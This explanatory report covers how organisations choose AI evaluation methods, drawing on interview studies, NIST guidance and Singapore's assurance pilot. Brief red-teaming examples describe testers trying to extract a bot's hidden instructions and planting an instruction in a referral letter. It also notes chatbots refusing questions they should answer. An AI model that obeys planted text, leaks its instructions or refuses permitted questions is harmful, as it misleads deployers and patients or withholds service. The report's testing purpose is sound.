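# How organisations choose among AI safety and evaluation methods

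## What is an organisation choosing among, and who makes the choice?

AI safety and evaluation methods are repeatable procedures for testing an AI system, monitoring it while it runs and shaping how it behaves. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot needs some of these methods, and so does a hospital that uses software to draft its letters. Such organisations typically rent a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarise and write) or buy a product that contains one, rather than build their own. They then have to decide how much and what kind of checking to do, and how far to trust the safety training that came with the model.

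A hypothetical hospital wants a tool to summarise patient records. A doctor opens the tool before an appointment and gets one page with the patient's diagnoses, current drugs, allergies and recent test results. The software vendor that sells the tool rents the language model inside it from an AI company. Changi General Hospital in Singapore entered a similar tool, a medical report summariser, in a pilot that paired 17 organisations with specialist firms that tested their AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the pilot and reported on it in its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

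### Developers and deployers

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, the deployer is the body that puts a system to use (here, the hospital), and the vendor stands between them. The EU's AI Act defines these roles a little differently. Under its definitions, which the Bundesnetzagentur (a German federal regulator) reproduces, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than private purposes. A "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The AI company and the vendor are therefore both providers, and a hospital that assembled its own summariser on a rented model would seem to be both a provider and a deployer.

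What each party can access matters more for the choice of method. The developer holds the training data and the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this white-box access. A firm that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which they describe as the most common position in practice. It has the logs, the prompts (including the system prompt, standing instructions that the software places before whatever the user types), the documents the system searches, and the record of any actions the system took, but not the weights or the training data. An outsider with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs.

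Dehghantanha and Homayoun write about investigating AI failures. In their example, a financial advisory firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, read the prompts and replay parts of the episode, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can check whether someone poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. An outside regulator sees harmful outputs and has to infer the rest. The same limits apply before release, since a firm that cannot look inside the model after a failure could not have done so beforehand either.

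Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress that these categories are idealised, and in practice access is partial. The hospital's vendor might withhold the system prompt and the logs, which would leave the hospital knowing little more than an outsider unless its contract provided otherwise.

The choice of model also matters. According to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the most powerful models run on their providers' own machines and users can only query them, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with the necessary hardware, run and inspect it, although the network is so complicated that its internals are hard to use. The provider of a rented model can also update it without telling users, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list among the obstacles to preserving evidence. A hospital that tested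 its summariser in March may be running a different model in June.

### The model and the product

Suppose the developer publishes excellent test results for its model. The hospital still does not know how its summariser will behave. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

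B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around the model (prompt, memory, retrieval of documents, user interface, tools) and C is the context: who the users are, what the task is and who oversees it. Knowing M settles B only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference, and in real deployments neither usually holds.

In their clinical example, two services run on the same model. One passes a doctor's question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model collect the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Given the same question about a drug interaction, the first service answers it and the second asks for the missing information first, a difference that no test of the shared model could detect.

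Faults in the hospital's summariser can also arise outside the model. If the retrieval step skips scanned letters, the model may accurately summarise a record that is missing a penicillin allergy. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) considers whether a component can share an environment with other software without harming it. An organisation can't determine this by examining the component alone.

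Testing happens at two levels. Model-level testing gives inputs to the model alone. Product-level testing, in the sense used by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) in *Results-Actionability Gap*, covers the complete system, including the interface and how people work with it. Other sources use different terms. The UK government's cross-departmental framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from "contextual" evaluations of what people manage to do with the model.

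Model-level results still help a buyer choose between models, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept them as evidence about the model. For the product, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends starting with output testing, which checks what the application produces without examining its internal parts. Component testing then examines the filters, the system prompt or the retrieval step, particularly when the outputs are unsatisfactory.

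### The methods

A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule. CSET compares it to a student's exam. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmarks keep conditions constant, so any difference in the answers must come from the systems themselves. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm AIDX tested HealthHub AI, a public health chatbot, on general benchmarks for unsafe content.

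A use-case test set consists of inputs made or collected for one application. For example, the firm Softserve tested Changi General Hospital's summariser on historical data. Where past cases are scarce or too ordinary, testers make new ones. For an anti-money-laundering assistant, the firm Resaro planted numerical and logical errors in 100 typical queries. The AI Verify Foundation lists such simulations as a separate method, but they belong with use-case test sets because they are also inputs for a single application.

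Red-teaming is an attempt by people or software to make a system fail. Unlike a benchmark, it lets the attacker read one answer before deciding what to try next. For example, testers from the firm Vulcan tried to get a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot to reveal confidential intellectual property and its hidden instructions.

Benchmarks, use-case test sets and red-teaming all supply inputs, but the system's outputs still need grading. A simple rule is enough when there is one right answer, but grading a summary takes judgement, either from a human expert or from an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another system's outputs, typically against written criteria. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites G-Eval as an example, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 scored generated text against explicit criteria without a reference answer.

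In third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer or deployer does the testing. The Singapore pilot's rules required an outside tester and a test of the application as well as the model. Outside testers' level of access varies considerably. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors and black-box access to independent researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

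So a single test can combine several methods. For example, an outside firm might run a use-case test set, have an LLM judge grade the results and ask a doctor to check a sample of the grades. Asking whether LLM judges are better than benchmarks makes little sense, because a judge grades the answers to questions that a benchmark supplies.

The remaining methods act on the system or on its outputs. Runtime monitoring checks inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. A familiar example is a filter that blocks inappropriate content. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a deployer can also screen inputs for attacks or read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. If something looks wrong, the deployer can log it, block it, raise an alarm or shut the system down.

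Human review means a person checks or approves outputs before or after they take effect. For example, a doctor might read and sign a machine-drafted referral, or a manager might go through a sample of last month's referrals.

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes the kinds they rated highly more likely. Alignment training changes the model's weights, so if the model is rented, the developer does the training, and the hospital influences it mainly by choosing which model to accept.

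For the invented hospital, the options look roughly like this:

| Method | What the hospital could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Compare published scores for the models inside rival tools | The name of each model, from the vendors |
| Use-case test set | Run 300 old records through the tool and compare the results with summaries that doctors wrote | Past records, a legal basis for using them, doctors' time |
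| Red-teaming | Hide a misleading instruction in a referral letter and see whether the tool obeys it | A copy of the tool away from live records, the vendor's consent |
| LLM judge | Have a second model check every statement in a summary against the record | A model cleared for patient data, doctors to check its grades |
| Third-party evaluation | Commission an outside firm to run the tests | A budget, the vendor's cooperation |
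| Runtime monitoring | Flag any summary that names a drug absent from the record | Live outputs and the matching records |
| Human review | Have a doctor confirm each summary, or audit a monthly sample | Staff time |
| Alignment training | Prefer a model whose developer trained it to admit gaps in its knowledge | The developer's documentation |

### What counts as passing

Someone also has to decide what the hospital wants to know from a test, how to measure that as a number, and what number is good enough. Van der Maden and colleagues call these the construct, the metric and the criterion, which this report calls the pass threshold. In their example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is the metric, and "F1 above 0.95" is the pass threshold.

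The F1 score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of what the tool reported that was right. Recall is the share of what it should have reported that it did report. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a batch of records contains 100 facts that belong in the summaries. The tool produces 95 statements, of which 90 match those facts and 5 are wrong. Precision is 90/95, or about 0.947, and recall is 90/100, or 0.90, which gives an F1 of about 0.923. The tool fails at a threshold of 0.95 but would have passed at 0.90.

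After choosing a construct, an organisation still has to choose a metric and a threshold. The hospital could have asked senior doctors for their opinion of the summaries, which van der Maden and colleagues would count as a measurement but not a metric, since it need not yield a number. F1 also gives missing and invented facts equal weight, which a doctor might well not do. The 0.95 threshold does not follow from the arithmetic. Van der Maden and colleagues regard setting thresholds as a value judgement, and IMDA leaves it to each organisation, reasoning that a medical diagnosis tool and a customer enquiry tool need different levels of accuracy.

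### Who has a say

Many people have a stake in these decisions. The UK framework is written for product managers, data scientists, test engineers, legal and ethics advisers, operational staff and outside assessors, and it assigns the decision on whether to proceed to senior owners and governance boards. In the hospital, the clinicians know which omissions would hurt someone. The engineers know what the tool records and where it is likely to break. The lawyers worry about patient data and liability, and the managers hold the budget and sign the contract. The vendor also has influence because it controls much of what others can inspect, and it wants the sale. Patients bear the consequences of a bad summary, but they take part in the decision only if the hospital arranges it.

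Those choosing a test will not all want the same thing from it. Burden and colleagues observe that deployers consider commercial viability, customers and reputation as well as safety when they evaluate systems, whereas regulators look for guarantees about risk and legal compliance.

Three inputs usually shape the choice. The first is a needs assessment, which identifies the harms that matter in a given use and therefore what a method must detect or prevent. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, sets out a four-stage procedure for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The second is the organisation's stated principles, the values or rules for AI that it has published, such as fairness or human control, and that its methods should serve. The third is stakeholder agreement among the clinicians, engineers,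 lawyers, managers, vendor and patients about what to test, who will test it and what result is acceptable.

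## Which methods do organisations use now, and how do they say they pick them?

Most of the evidence on current practice comes from interviews and surveys of people who build AI products. They report relying heavily on human judgement, alongside automated methods, and few describe a systematic way of choosing between methods. Many of them, like the hospital's vendor, build on a model they rent, so their answers are only indirect evidence about organisations like the hospital.

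### What teams do

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, including engineers, designers, data scientists and researchers, at organisations ranging from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Of these practitioners, 17 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject-matter experts, 13 ran automated tests and 12 began with informal checks.

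Interviewees used the term "vibe checks" for informal checks in which someone types in some requests, reads the responses and forms an impression. Only three interviewees could explain clearly what they did. One person, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and entered marks out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. This person said the final judgement was still "based on vibes".

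Teams often collected user feedback through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and several interviewees doubted its value. A legal research tool can go wrong in many specific ways, and a thumbs-down does not identify which one occurred. Teams learned more from watching people use the product. In one test of a voice assistant for cars, the system did something only roughly related to the request. The user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what they wanted, but the engineers considered it a bug.

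Experts often stayed involved throughout development. For example, lawyers checked legal accuracy, and interior designers on a retail project scored the system's outputs one by one.

For automated evaluation, some teams consulted public leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model. None ran a full benchmark suite, such as the widely used multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, on their product. One interviewee called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Three teams used an LLM judge, and another interviewee had considered one but rejected it as a black box.

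A larger study found similar results for agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) conducted 20 case studies through interviews and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Of those responses, 86 were about systems in production or in a pilot with real users.

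In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark set. Pan and colleagues use "benchmark" for any curated set of tasks with expected answers, including what this report calls a use-case test set, so these teams had neither a public test nor a fixed test of their own. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B testing, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Of the other five teams, one wrote its set from scratch with expert answers, and four assembled theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

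The interviews suggest why so few teams had a test set. Regulated fields have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One supplier of communication agents had different tools and local dialogue for every client, so no single test set would fit them all. Programming agents are easier to test because a team can compile the code and run its tests within minutes. But a mistake by an AI agent in insurance may surface only when the insurer loses money or a patient's approval arrives late.

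The survey's figures on methods need more caution because only 31 respondents answered that question. Human checking was the most common answer, given by 23 people (74%), followed by LLM judges with 16 (52%) and rule-based checks with 13 (42%). The respondents were not a random sample of all such teams, and even if they had been, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

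Pan and colleagues conclude that deployed agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but their survey question cannot show this because respondents could select several methods and did not rank them. The human category also combines experts who test a system before release with staff who approve its actions in use, and a deployer would have to plan and pay for these separately.

The case studies support the conclusion better. Every team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs. The judge scored its confidence in each response. An expert reviewed low-confidence cases, and people checked a random sample of the rest. Teams also restricted what their agents could do. Six gave them read-only access, so an agent could propose a repair to a live system but an engineer had to carry it out. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

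### Releasing changes without human approval

Some firms let automated test results alone approve a change to a live system. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys that VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran among its readers and panel members. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said they already let test results alone approve certain changes or were building towards it within a year. In August the share was 56%. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

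The August figure combines the 32% of firms that already allowed unreviewed changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were working towards allowing them. The combined figure can therefore fall without any firm withdrawing a permission it had already given.

The two surveys also reached separate, self-selected groups. More of August's 140 respondents had the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July). Plumb points out that the share also fell among those with the final say, from 88% to 61%, so seniority does not explain the change. The groups seem to have differed in other ways, which might explain it. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is hard to believe that companies' actual use changed that much.

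The starting point is also uncertain. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in late July, reported the share as two-thirds of 157 firms. If that figure excludes firms without autonomous agents, the 75% may have been a temporary high. If it includes them, both figures could come from the same answers, because the choice of base changed the August result by nine points (47% of all respondents, 56% of those with agents).

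In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported at least one case in the previous year in which a system passed internal tests and then failed in front of a customer. Such failures give firms a reason for caution, but Plumb does not claim that they caused the shift. She suggests that firms are distinguishing between using automated tests to assess a system and treating a pass as enough to release it. This fits the case studies by Pan and colleagues, in which people reviewed what the LLM judges had scored.

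### The reasons people give

Fourteen of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described choosing metrics on practical grounds. One preferred measurements that the team could "actively do something to improve" and could easily interpret. Another reused measurements from earlier software that did not use language models. Others consulted outside sources or invented criteria for the specific case.

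A data scientist working on content moderation chose the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number". The team could have reported precision and recall separately, but it wanted a figure that colleagues could follow without knowing what an F1 score was. From a single score, though, the hospital's doctors could not tell which facts the summariser had missed or got wrong.

These are sensible reasons for someone running a project, but they have less to do with whether the metric tracks the harm that matters. The reason closest to that concern, a preference for numbers the team can improve, could still steer attention towards faults that are easy to fix.

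Choosing a whole approach was harder than choosing a metric. Thirteen interviewees struggled to decide whether to use an LLM judge or user feedback, whom to involve and how to organise the work. One said there was no systematic way to choose. Another looked at published frameworks, found them all academic and untested in products, and built something in-house without knowing whether it was sound. Some teams launched without evaluating at all. One team chose to measure "groundedness", whether the source documents support an answer, because it met the least resistance from colleagues.

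These self-reports are weak evidence about motives. A person who inherited a metric from the last project may sincerely describe it as easy to interpret, and an interviewer can't tell whether that was the reason for the choice or a later justification. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded people's accounts of their work and did not observe it. They also recruited through professional networks, which probably favoured people already interested in evaluation and missed teams that had given up on it. Practice may well be more informal than their sample suggests.

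The wider literature has the same weakness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews and 28 used surveys. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and two used controlled experiments.

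An experiment could give similar teams the same choice of methods, vary one thing, such as whether a method is already familiar or how well it detects faults, and see whether the choice changes. Little work of this kind exists, so researchers know a good deal about the reasons people give but much less about what would have changed their minds. A survey of users also can't establish that a method works, because someone who is satisfied with a test may never have learned what it missed.

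### When results lead nowhere

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. It was the most common problem in the study.

One cause is vague feedback. A team building a chatbot asked a range of people to try it, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team accepted this, though its own members had not noticed it. But the team could not tell from the word "patronising" whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the course of the conversation.

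A precise score can be just as unhelpful, because a low one could come from the wording of the prompt, the model, the retrieval of documents, settings such as temperature (which controls how randomly each word is chosen), or several of these in combination. One interviewee described having to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause, and another said that it was sometimes easier to start again.

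Some teams had not decided what they would do about a bad result. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5, and whether they would withdraw it. The best answer was that they would "monitor for trends". Another interviewee said that when results arrive late in development, everyone prefers to release the product and deal with the problem afterwards, but the known fault then stays because nobody will pay to fix it.

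These two problems affect a builder and a buyer differently. If the hospital finds that its summariser leaves out one fact in ten, the vendor needs to know whether the retrieval step skipped some letters or the model ignored them. The hospital can refuse the tool, restrict it to simple cases or require a doctor to check every summary without knowing the cause, but it needs to have decided beforehand what rate of omission it would accept. A test that cannot locate a fault is therefore still useful to a buyer, but mainly to one that has set a pass threshold.

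Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that builders change one thing at a time, measure the effect and record it. One interviewee used a technique from safety engineering, in which the team lists what must not happen, derives requirements from the list and ties each test to a requirement. A failed test at least shows which requirement the system has broken. These suggestions come from the experience of the more successful teams, and the study did not test whether they help other teams.

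### What has changed since 2022

A 2022 study by Zhou and colleagues, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 61 people to examine how people evaluated text-generating systems shortly before the boom in large language models. Of those surveyed, 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible, and 71% trusted manual inspection over automated methods. The sample was largely academic, and 77% evaluated mainly to report results in papers, so it is a poor baseline for companies. Zhou and colleagues also found that people confused the quality they cared about with the number they used to measure it, and van der Maden and colleagues saw the same confusion three years later.

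For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, a study of how to test language models inside commercial products, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, a rate below 3%, and 182 of those respondents went on to the part about language models. Manual effort was the most common complaint, reported by 76.6% of respondents. Van der Maden and colleagues mistakenly cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. Metric selection tended to be ad hoc, according to 46.5%, and 36.3% said that their teams lacked proper or consistent ways to evaluate.

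LLM judges were already common at Microsoft. Of the respondents, 50.6% had tried them, and only 3.3% had tried them and found them not useful. Yet 65.6% agreed that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often needed repeating. These findings are compatible if teams use the judge for a first pass and have people check the results, as some did. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using judges where a better method was available. For example, some used them to check whether generated code was syntactically correct, which ordinary software can determine exactly.

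The arrival of LLM judges is probably the clearest change since 2022, though these studies don't show how widespread they are. About half of respondents used them at Microsoft and in the survey by Pan and colleagues, compared with three of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed. The samples differ in resources and type of product, and all are small or self-selected. Teams may also have become more selective about metrics. Zhou and colleagues found people trying everything available, while the interviewees in 2025 tended to pick a few metrics they could act on. Teams have relied on human inspection throughout, but the percentages can't be compared over time because one study measured trust, another effort and a third use.

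The review by Deng and colleagues covers responsible AI, a broader field that includes fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. They report a shift around 2023. In earlier studies, people who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public incident, and some found biases by chance. Many had never heard of the software toolkits for measuring fairness. More recent studies describe dedicated staff, established testing procedures, internal audits and, in some companies, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets.

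This mostly compares different studies with different participants, so part of the shift could reflect whom the researchers interviewed. One study avoided the problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people around them were taking AI ethics more seriously, which may or may not have changed how anyone tested.

Formal practice can also be poor. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people lack the expertise or training for the work, and a similar number report that companies give it low priority. In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

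Most of the studies in the review concern predictive AI, which scores or classifies, as when a bank estimates the risk of a loan. It is unclear how far the shift extends to products built on language models. The people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025 sound much like those in the earlier half of the review. Eleven were trying to turn improvised tests into something reusable, and most had not got as far as they wanted. Perhaps organisations developed procedures for predictive AI and then had to start again with language models.

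### Are informal checks a weakness?

Researchers disagree about the value of manual testing. Zhou and colleagues describe practitioners as being in an "in-between phase", which implies that better metrics would eventually replace much of the manual work. Nahar and colleagues treat manual testing mainly as a burden because it is laborious and inefficient. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models. There is often no single right answer to compare an output with, public benchmarks do not match the task, and users can legitimately differ over what is good. Under these conditions, a person reading the outputs may notice something that no available metric measures.

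In the best examples, informal checks led to more systematic ones. One interviewee, a data scientist working on tools for law enforcement, first tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for. He then generated a larger set of responses with different models and settings and asked users to rate them. Another interviewee kept a list of what he had liked and disliked in the outputs and turned it into written criteria. Both would probably have struggled to write a good test without looking at the outputs first.

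The evidence that informal checks are good enough on their own is much weaker. It consists of practitioners vouching for a method they use, and some of the same people called their evaluations "not at all scientific". The study did not compare the faults found by informal checks with those found by other methods. The patronising chatbot is evidence against relying on a team's own impressions, because an outside user noticed a problem the team had missed.

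Van der Maden and colleagues also want teams to record their impressions and develop them into repeatable tests, which narrows the disagreement to whether human interpretation will still be needed once better metrics exist. An organisation choosing a method today can leave that question open and ask what it needs the check to establish. Trying a tool out for an afternoon is a reasonable way to start finding out what kinds of mistake it makes.

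It is a poor way to show that a serious fault is rare. If a fault affects a proportion p of outputs and each output is independent of the others, the chance of meeting it at least once in n outputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the hospital's summariser drops an allergy from one summary in a hundred, a doctor who reads 20 summaries has about an 18% chance of finding at least one such error, while a test on 300 records has about a 95% chance. Both figures assume that the reader compares each summary with the patient's record, since a summary with a missing allergy can look fine on its own.

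## How does an organisation work out what a method must detect or prevent?

A hospital will test its summariser for missing allergies only if someone has realised that a missing allergy could hurt a patient. A needs assessment is meant to identify such harms before anyone compares methods. The organisation describes how people will use the system, lists who could be harmed and how, and ranks the harms. It then decides what evidence would show each harm and looks for a method that can supply it.

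### From a use to a test

The description of the use needs more detail than "summarises patient records". In the hypothetical hospital, a doctor reads the summary a few minutes before an appointment and may prescribe based on it. An omission from the summary would do far less damage if a clerk were using the tool to sort old files.

The people who could be harmed are often not the users. IMDA's example is a medical diagnosis app, which doctors use but which also affects their patients. Staff habits also affect the risk. Doctors who have found the summariser reliable for six months may stop opening the full record, which makes its next mistake more dangerous.

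For the ranking, IMDA suggests factors that affect severity and likelihood. Severity is higher if the output can affect someone's health or life opportunities, if the people affected are vulnerable, or if the application connects to other systems. Likelihood is higher if the application acts without human oversight, accepts open-ended requests or runs on a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. A large volume of output also raises the likelihood, because reviewers get tired and miss things.

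Suppose the hospital produces 2,000 summaries a week, of which 100 give a wrong date for a past appointment and two omit an allergy. The hospital would still rank the missing allergies first because omitting an allergy could kill a patient.

The next steps might produce a list like this one:

| Harm | Evidence that would show it | Method that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits an allergy and the doctor prescribes the drug | Share of recorded allergies missing from summaries | Use-case test set of records that contain allergies |
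| The summary lists a drug the patient does not take | Drugs in the summary with no match in the record | Use-case test set, runtime monitoring |
| Summaries are worse for patients whose letters are scanned | Error rates for scanned and typed records | Use-case test set, split by type of record |
| Text hidden in a referral letter changes the summary | The tool obeys a planted instruction | Red-teaming |
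| Doctors stop checking the record | How often doctors open it before prescribing | Monitoring of access logs |

Testing the tool's outputs would not reveal the last of these harms, because every summary could be correct even as doctors lost the habit of checking.

The hospital also has to decide when it needs the evidence. A monthly audit would detect missing allergies, but only after doctors had prescribed. To prevent the harm, the hospital needs a check before the doctor acts, such as an automatic comparison of each summary with the allergy field in the record. The monthly audit is probably enough for wrong appointment dates.

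IMDA advises organisations to set the pass threshold before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. They can revise it later for a good reason, such as another safeguard now catching the fault. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", which a system must pass however well it does on other tests. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses both approaches. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, but even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation and a fix.

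A system can pass a hard gate of zero failures and still fail occasionally, because very rare failures take very large tests to find. In a contribution to the AI Verify Foundation report on the Singapore pilot, the co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per category of risk. That number is too low, since the formula used above for the chance of finding a missing allergy in 20 or 300 summaries gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure even once is only 63%. Few deployers could run tests of that size for every harm they can think of, so they have to rank the harms.

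### How NIST orders the work

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, follows much the same order. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, map establishes the context and identifies risks, measure assesses those risks, and manage covers the response.

Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents the system's purpose, its users, its setting, the relevant laws and its possible good and bad effects. Under Map 5.1, it estimates how likely and how large each effect is, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. A hospital that starts by discussing tests may never seriously consider not using the tool.

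Under Measure 1.1, the organisation selects methods and metrics for the risks it has mapped, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. The companion playbook, NIST's *Measure*, recommends recording the criteria for choosing metrics, the metrics considered but not used, and the justification for leaving a risk unmeasured.

The record of unmeasured risks may be the most valuable part for a deployer. Suppose the hospital cannot find out how often doctors rely on the summary alone. If it documents this, the managers who approve the tool know what the test results leave out, and someone may propose a partial remedy, such as observing a few consultations. Without the record, managers could mistake good scores for a complete assessment.

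NIST expects most organisations to start with the map function once they have governance in place, and then to move back and forth between the functions, though it does not insist on a fixed order. This flexibility makes sense because a test may uncover a harm that nobody had listed, but it also lets an organisation choose its tests first and then describe the risks to match. The OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, also starts its framework for bank examiners with a system's defined purpose and permitted use, then moves to risk classification and, much later, testing.

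NIST still publishes its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) but is revising it. According to the web edition, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Measure 1.1 mentions none of these, so Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish the context, seems more likely to change.

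### What the Singapore pilot did

The AI Verify Foundation describes four choices in designing a test: the risk, the metric, the dataset fed into the application and the evaluator that assesses the output. The Singapore pilot took 17 deployers and 16 testing firms through these steps in early 2025. Each deployer identified the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined some of them in the time available.

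Some deployers began with a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated each one for their own use. The bank Standard Chartered did this with its tester, PwC. Others began with what mattered to them and to the people affected, without consulting regulatory frameworks first. Fourtitude, which provides a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was concerned about content that might offend the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A generic list would probably have called this "offensive content" and left out the details a tester needs. The foundation considers the second approach faster but warns that a deployer may have to justify its decisions afterwards.

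MIND Interview, which makes a tool for screening job candidates, gave priority to detecting unfair bias. Its metric was the impact ratio, usually defined as one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The test covered sex, race and the two combined, because a tool can pass women and Black candidates at reasonable rates overall while passing very few Black women. The ratio does not show whether the tool rejected people who could have done the job, so it measures only one kind of fairness.

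Changi General Hospital's summariser reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should have another examination (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The hospital was worried about wrong facts and wrong recommendations. Its tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with an expert's version, then added two tests. One compared the extracted facts with a correct list. The other ran the facts through the decision tree behind the medical guideline and checked whether the summariser's recommendation matched the result.

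These additions help locate a fault. If the tool reports two polyps where there were four, the extraction has failed. If it counts correctly but recommends the wrong interval, the fault is in the recommendation. Both tests could run as ordinary scripts, without an LLM judge. A general score for summary quality might have hidden either fault, because it can weight every statement equally, even though a wrong polyp count may make the whole summary useless.

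Standard Chartered's tool drafts emails that its relationship managers send to wealth management clients. The bank's priority was compliance with regulations and internal rules on investment advice. The foundation lists two kinds of metric for the tool. For accuracy, PwC measured the rates of hallucination (invented content) and contradiction. For robustness, it measured the cosine similarity of drafts generated from the same inputs. To do this, software converts each draft into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculates

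cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the vectors for two drafts. The result approaches 1 as the drafts become more alike.

Neither metric measures compliance directly, because the tool could produce accurate, almost identical drafts that all recommend an unsuitable investment. The foundation presents its metrics as examples, so PwC may have tested compliance another way. But an organisation that used only these two would not have measured its main concern.

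The type of risk largely determined the test data. Testers used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check whether an application answered correctly from its deployer's own documents. They used red-teaming when they had to adapt to the system's answers, including on internal tools that a malicious employee could exploit. They tested an application's normal work with use-case data and unusual situations with simulations. At Changi Airport, for example, Guardrails AI devised user personas with help from the business staff and used the personas to generate large numbers of prompts. The airport also wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered, a harm that teams focused on unsafe answers can easily overlook.

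Simulations featured in 10 of the 17 use cases, other use-case data in nine, red-teaming in seven and benchmarks in five. Suitable data were hard to find or generate for 13 of the 17. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) lists the lack of a representative sample among the difficulties in its case study of Standard Chartered.

The foundation reports that 14 testers used LLM judges for grading, 13 used human reviewers, 10 used rules and four used smaller models. Its table gives slightly different totals (13 for LLM judges, 14 for human reviewers and nine for rules). On either count, at least 10 of the 17 use cases must have involved both LLM judges and human reviewers. The reviewers graded small, specialised tests and checked the LLM judges' scores, since the judges make mistakes too.

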